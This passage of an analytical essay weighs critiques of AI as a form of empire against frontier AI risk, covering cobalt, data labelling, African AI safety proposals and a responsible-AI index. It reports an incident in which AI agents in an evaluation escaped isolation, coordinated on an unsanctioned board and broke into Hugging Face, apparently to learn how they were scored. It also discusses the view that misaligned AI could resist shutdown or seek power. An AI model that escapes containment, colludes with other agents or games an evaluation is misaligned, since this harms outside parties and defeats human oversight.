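These cases differ most clearly from colonial rule in how much coercion they involve. In Leopold's Congo, soldiers took hostages and killed or mutilated people to enforce rubber quotas. Large mining companies and data-labelling firms today rely on wages and the lack of better jobs to get workers. Biometric scanning of refugees for aid is closer to coercion, since refusing a scan may mean going without food, but its purpose is to distribute aid rather than to take something from the refugees.

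Sometimes a country's own government closes off the other options. Congo's government has given a state company the exclusive right to buy cobalt from small-scale miners, partly to make the trade traceable and improve conditions. In Bangladesh, clients and platforms hold workers back by forbidding them to show finished work to future employers.

Much of the value of cobalt and data work is captured abroad, but the same is true of many ordinary exports, including coffee and clothing. By that test alone, most world trade would be colonial. The comparison with colonialism also requires dependency, which differs between minerals and labour. Battery makers can't easily replace Congo's cobalt at short notice because Congo supplies most of the world's cobalt, whereas an AI company can move labelling from Kenya to the Philippines or Venezuela. Kenyan workers may therefore have less bargaining power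 than Congo's government, even though AI companies need their work more directly.

### Objections and replies

Hao accepts that contracts are not conquest. In the AI Now Institute interview, she argues that colonialism left many countries without capital, so they offer people, minerals and data because they have little else to bargain with. This explains how a voluntary agreement can be unfair, but it doesn't show that the buyer is an empire, since the same history weakens these countries in every industry.

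Tibor Dessewffy's *Too early to tell* argues, against Hao's *Empire of AI*, that AI exploits and sometimes worsens an already unequal economy but didn't create it. He also finds Hao's analogy with empire undeveloped, because its only explicit historical parallel is a brief comparison with the British East India Company. Adams already accepts that the inequality is older than AI, but she still has to show what AI adds to it. The data work is new, and so is the use of people's language to train products for sale, but cobalt mining would look much the same without AI.

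Similar books have also drawn criticism for how they portray Africans. In *Cobalt Red* (2023), Siddharth Kara argues that little has changed in Congo since colonial times. Katz-Lavigne and Lukobo, in a review also titled *Cobalt Red*, reply that he rehashes colonial stereotypes. *Who wants to hear about White Saviourism gone wrong?*, published in African Arguments, attributes the book's success to scenes of horror that match what Western readers already expect of Africa. Adams risks feeding the same expectations by naming a section after *Heart of Darkness*, though she may intend the title ironically. Her comparison with colonialism undermines itself if it reduces Congolese people to background, as colonial writing did.

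Defenders of data work say it may pay better than the alternatives. The Bangladeshi workers' pride in their jobs supports this, and Dessewffy makes a similar point about Venezuelans who survived hyperinflation by labelling data. But in Kenya, by *Time*'s figures, the lowest-paid OpenAI labellers took home $1.32 an hour when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52, and they spent their days reading about violence and abuse. Even when data work is someone's best option, it can be badly paid for what it demands.

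The choices of governments in poorer countries also matter, as Congo has shown. In February 2025 it banned cobalt exports to raise prices, a step no colony could have taken against its rulers, and it later replaced the ban with quotas. The price of cobalt hydroxide, the main form Congo exports, rose by more than 300% during the year. At four times the old price, the basic 2026 quota of 87,000 tonnes would bring in about three-quarters more than a full year's output of about 197,000 tonnes did before. The strategy has limits. Indonesia produced more cobalt in 2025 than Congo exported, and the IEA expects cobalt-free batteries to restrain demand. Higher prices also won't by themselves move refining to Congo.

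Governments can also extract data from their own citizens. India built its own biometric identity system, Aadhaar, and the Pulitzer Center reports that a four-year-old in Jharkhand couldn't enrol for preschool meals without an Aadhaar number. Her exclusion resembles the pressure on refugees in Jordan, but the state responsible is a former colony. Critics of Aadhaar argue, including in another AI Now Institute interview, that corporate ambition drove the project, but even if they are right, the Indian government chose to tie food to the system.

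China is the hardest country to place in a division between North and South. Its companies lead in Congolese mining and in refining, and they also buy data work from Africa. *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models* (Dosunmu and Waithira, 2025) describes a man in Nairobi awake at three in the morning, deciding whether video clips are in slow motion. Adams's argument allows for this, since she counts China among the leading powers and her definition of empire doesn't require the dominant power to be Western. But the more of the supply chain China controls, the less the inequality within it can be explained simply as a continuation of European rule.

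## The challenge to putting frontier risks first

In November 2023, political and technology leaders met at Bletchley Park in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit, which focused on the dangers of frontier models. Britain, the United States, Japan and several other governments then founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test such models. Further summits followed in South Korea and France. No African country had an institute by August 2025, as Segun, Adams and colleagues note in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025). Kenya had nonetheless joined the institutes' international network.

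Adams's work challenges these priorities through four claims. The boldest is that inequality is a greater threat than anything frontier models might do. The closest source for this claim is the publisher's description of her book, which calls growing inequality "the single biggest threat to the transformative potential of AI". This compares inequality with other obstacles to AI doing good, not with human extinction. Comparing it with extinction would mean weighing a harm that is already happening against one that may never happen but would be irreversible.

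According to EthicsLab's account of the Cape Town launch, Adams also ties existential warnings to the power struggle between the United States and China. The wording of this claim about motive is the hosts', including their remark that she makes the link "perhaps more nefariously".

Another claim is that the dangers of frontier models are universal but their distribution and impact will be unequal. Segun and colleagues make this claim and cite Adams's book in support. The last claim is that poorer countries have too little say in defining safety. On UN Geneva's podcast, Adams argues that fair AI governance needs research and policy led by Africa and the rest of the majority world. Inter Press Service's *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South* (2025) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres making a similar point, that fair governance of AI means confronting "deeper,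 structural imbalances" in the global system.

Someone can accept the claims about unequal risk and unequal say without giving frontier risks lower priority. If a catastrophe would hurt poor countries most, their governments have more reason to worry about it.

### Motives and dangers

Whether an AI system can escape its developers' control depends on the system, not the motives of the people warning about it. This would be true even if American officials warned of catastrophe only to justify keeping advanced chips from China. Nuclear weapons could destroy cities even though American and Soviet leaders both exploited the fear of them during the Cold War.

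Motive does matter when the only evidence for a danger is the word of someone who profits from the fear. It also matters in judging remedies, because a rule that restrains only its proposer's rivals deserves more suspicion than one that also restrains its proposer. *The Record* reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two US House committees had called American firms' use of Chinese AI models a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work. That case clearly involves both danger and rivalry, although the danger is dependence on China, not extinction.

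Some people who warn of catastrophe have little to gain from either power's victory, including African researchers whose arguments come up below.

### The African agenda

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* appeared nine months after the book, with Adams as the second of 25 authors. It treats AI safety as covering social, economic and environmental harm as well as technical failure and existential risk. It borrows its structure from the three categories of the International AI Safety Report 2025, a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit and that the paper calls the field's gold standard.

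Malicious use includes election deepfakes and police surveillance. In Uganda, the police say facial recognition has helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists fear its use against dissent. Malfunctions include errors and bias in models trained mainly on European and American data. Systemic risks include the loss of outsourced jobs, data centres' water use and the dumping of electronic waste.

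Segun and colleagues borrow the phrase "loss of control" loosely. In the International AI Safety Report, it means a type of malfunction in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. Segun and colleagues apply it to malicious use, and write about drones that kill civilians by accident and armed groups that might seize military AI in countries such as Nigeria and Mali. They define misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend, in a footnote and say little more about it.

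Only 11 of the 41 African states measured (26.8%) showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, even though a government policy, a government action or a project by a non-state group was enough to count. Kenya was the only country with all three. The data stop in November 2023, before the African Union adopted its AI strategy, so the figure was already old when the agenda came out.

The agenda makes five proposals:

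- Governments would base their AI rules on human rights and give priority to the people most exposed to economic harm.
- An African AI Safety Institute would test locally built models, and would seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models as well.
- Schools, online courses and public campaigns would teach people about AI and its risks.
- An early-warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages.
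- An annual African Union forum, with a mandate of at least ten years, would draft model regulations and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states.

Most of this extends the book. The agenda applies Adams's concerns about unequal harm and unequal say to a field that the book, in EthicsLab's account, regards with suspicion. It also keeps her distrust of both great powers, likening their strategies in Africa to a "digital land grab". But the agenda treats AI safety as something Africans should join and reshape, which is a real shift from treating existential warnings as part of a contest for power. It has 25 authors, so it is hard to know how much of that shift is Adams's own. The agenda doesn't withdraw the claim about motive or say whether inequality or loss of control is worse.

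### What governments have written down

The 26.8% came from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025. Researchers in each country answered a survey of up to 382 questions about laws, policies, government projects and civil society. Government policy makes up 60% of a country's score and civil society's engagement 10%. The other 30% comes from background conditions such as the rule of law and the price of devices. A country loses points if there is credible evidence that its government has used AI in ways that seriously threaten rights.

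| Measure | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 55 | 27 |
| Policy areas covered, out of 17 | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Covered cases with binding rules | 58% | 22% |
| Covered cases with evidence of implementation | 66% | 45% |

A "case" is one policy area in one country. Multiplying the second row by the third shows that the average Northern country has binding rules in about six of the 17 areas, and the average Southern country in about one. The European Union is responsible for much of the recent difference. Its AI Act and related laws account for 51 of the 76 cases that have gained binding rules since the first edition. Of the other 25, 16 were in the North and nine in the South.

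The overall scores are harder to interpret. Background conditions favour rich countries whatever their AI policy, so part of the 28-point gap reflects wealth. The South includes China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia because the index follows a UN classification of developing economies. Individual countries also depart from the pattern. Peru's 2025 decree, for example, is binding in 13 policy areas, more than the average Northern country covers with rules of any kind.

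The index's third key finding, the most directly relevant to the frontier-risk framing, is that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and neglect human harms. About 30 countries have adopted a safety and security framework since the first edition, ten of them in Europe and five in Africa. Most of these frameworks deal with robustness, reliability, security and protection against system failure or misuse. The researchers also found credible evidence that 35 governments had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, and more than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance. Only 49 countries have a framework on AI-enabled misinformation and violence, and only 29 show evidence of implementing one.

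Adams and colleagues name some exceptions. Bangladesh's 2025 cyber security ordinance makes it a crime to use digital tools, explicitly including AI, for sexual harassment or child abuse material. Australia has outlawed sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, and The Gambia requires internet providers and the police to protect children online.

This is good evidence that governments have left gaps. It is weaker evidence against the frontier-risk framing, because a rule about reliability or cybersecurity may have nothing to do with catastrophe. Adams and colleagues call technical safeguards essential, and they don't show that work on these safeguards delayed work on surveillance or deepfakes. The index measures what governments have written and done, not how much harm people suffer or how AI companies behave, so it can't show whether inequality or a frontier model is the greater threat.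 Even the count of 35 governments is uncertain, because abuses are easier to find in countries with a free press. The list includes Canada, Germany and Japan as well as China, Myanmar and Uganda.

### The case for caring about catastrophe

Some researchers who share Adams's concern for poorer countries want those countries to take catastrophic risk more seriously. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that countries outside the United States, China and Europe can also affect whether AI causes a global catastrophe. Companies may train dangerous models in data centres in India, Singapore or Brazil. Developers there may also retrain powerful, openly released models into riskier ones. And AI companies depend on workers in poorer countries to rate their models' answers, which shapes how the models behave. The data workers discussed in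 the previous section therefore have a part in making AI safe, as well as a claim to better pay.

The other half of their argument comes from diplomacy. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India led developing countries in insisting that rich nations cut emissions first, and the agreement adopted that principle. In 2001, a campaign led by South Africa helped win a World Trade Organization declaration that made it easier for poor countries to get cheap copies of patented medicines. These victories show that poorer countries can shape global rules. But in both cases they won looser obligations for themselves, and a similar victory in negotiations on AI could weaken safety rules. Abungu and colleagues recognise this danger, writing that governments may support weaker international rules and lax labour laws if they come to believe that highly capable AI is essential for development.

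The 2023 article assumes that an AI catastrophe is plausible. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues argue the point at more length in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper published in December 2024 by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They describe six risks from systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable work: a harsher economy, deadlier wars, more durable dictatorships, mass manipulation, the subordination of local cultures, and mass death from misaligned AI. They link most of these to weaknesses that many poorer countries already have, such as corrupt courts, which leave citizens with little defence against AI surveillance.

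Adams could easily accept five of the six, since they are largely her own concerns made worse by stronger machines. Misaligned AI is the exception. Abungu and colleagues argue that developers can't yet specify human intentions precisely, and that the people who rate a model's answers sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake. A capable system with the wrong goal might resist shutdown or seek power. Their evidence in 2024 was slight, consisting mainly of programs that won games by exploiting glitches. They also argue that mass death in poorer countries would be especially unfair if the technology had been built in rich countries and mostly for their benefit.

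They conclude that poorer countries should act before such systems arrive. Domestic law can do little about online software hosted in data centres abroad, so they recommend expert study groups, national policies on highly capable AI, and coalitions to pressure AI companies and Western governments.

Neither paper responds to Adams by name, and the two sides overlap. Abungu and Adan also co-wrote the African agenda. In their article with Malonza, they conclude that catastrophic AI risk is one of several important concerns, and they say explicitly that they aren't claiming it is the most significant problem anyone could work on.

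### The Hugging Face break-in and the diplomacy of 2026

Better evidence about loss of control came in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

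A break-in at one company doesn't show how likely human extinction is, but it makes loss of control much harder to dismiss as a story that great powers tell for their own purposes. It also exposes a gap in Adams's later work. The African agenda's passage on loss of control concerns weapons and armed groups, and the index leaves out company conduct, so neither would have drawn a government's attention to this kind of failure.

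The incident supports Adams on the question of who has a say. Developers in Lagos and Nairobi who build on free models have as much reason to want Hugging Face secure as developers in San Francisco. Yet an American evaluator investigated the attack, and African governments had no institute of their own to send. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

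Diplomats have also made some progress, but not much. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to *The Next Web*. The United States and China did not sign. Al Jazeera reported that two weeks later, Guterres asked all countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight. Also in November, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start writing rules for autonomous weapons, one of the concerns in the African agenda. *The Science Diplomat* reported that they had not decided whether the rules would be binding, and that the United States had proposed a path to a nonbinding agreement.

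The United States and China have stayed out of agreements like the Paris Call, which suggests that they care more about keeping their freedom of action than about using talk of catastrophe to extend their control. If they mainly used such talk for control, we might expect them to lead these agreements and write the terms. Their absence fits Adams's picture of two states competing for a prize, but in this case the competition has made them less willing to act on severe risks.

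### Whether the two priorities compete

Putting frontier risks first can draw scarce attention away from other problems with AI. In 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society, and they blamed a shortage of expertise and money. If a ministry has only a few AI specialists, working on misaligned AI leaves them less time for facial recognition. Segun and colleagues fear the same problem on a larger scale, with powerful states setting a technical agenda that leaves out jobs and livelihoods.

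There is less sign that frontier safety competes for money with work on surveillance and labour abuses. Britain founded one of the first safety institutes, and its foreign ministry also helps to pay for the Global Index. Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds AI projects, writes in a foreword to the index that funders have preferred training and conferences to work that challenges power. The numbers support this, since 106 countries have some activity on AI literacy but only 28 have set up independent oversight bodies. By his account, work on surveillance and labour abuses has lost out mainly to easier projects rather than to frontier safety.

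Legislation can address both priorities. The index counts EU legislation, including the AI Act, as binding protection in ten policy areas, among them technical safety, children's rights, labour protections and misinformation.

Work on frontier safety and work on inequality can also share institutions, as Singapore has shown. In 2025 it tested AI systems in ten Asia-Pacific languages across nine countries. Adams and colleagues report that the safeguards were weaker in the regional languages than in English, and that more attempts to break them succeeded. A safety institute that tests models in Hausa or Amharic would therefore be working on frontier safety and reducing inequality at once. Such testing might also bring economic benefits. The Global Center on AI Governance's *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* warns that African countries without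 adequate safety standards could be shut out of global markets.

The priorities conflict most sharply over models that anyone can download. These models make poorer countries less dependent on foreign companies, but Abungu, Malonza and Adan fear that someone could retrain one into a dangerous system. Restricting their release would reduce that risk but deepen the dependence that Adams objects to. Segun and colleagues warn that terrorist groups use open AI tools for propaganda. They also note that models retrained on local data are likely to be more accurate and less biased, but they don't say which models should stay open.
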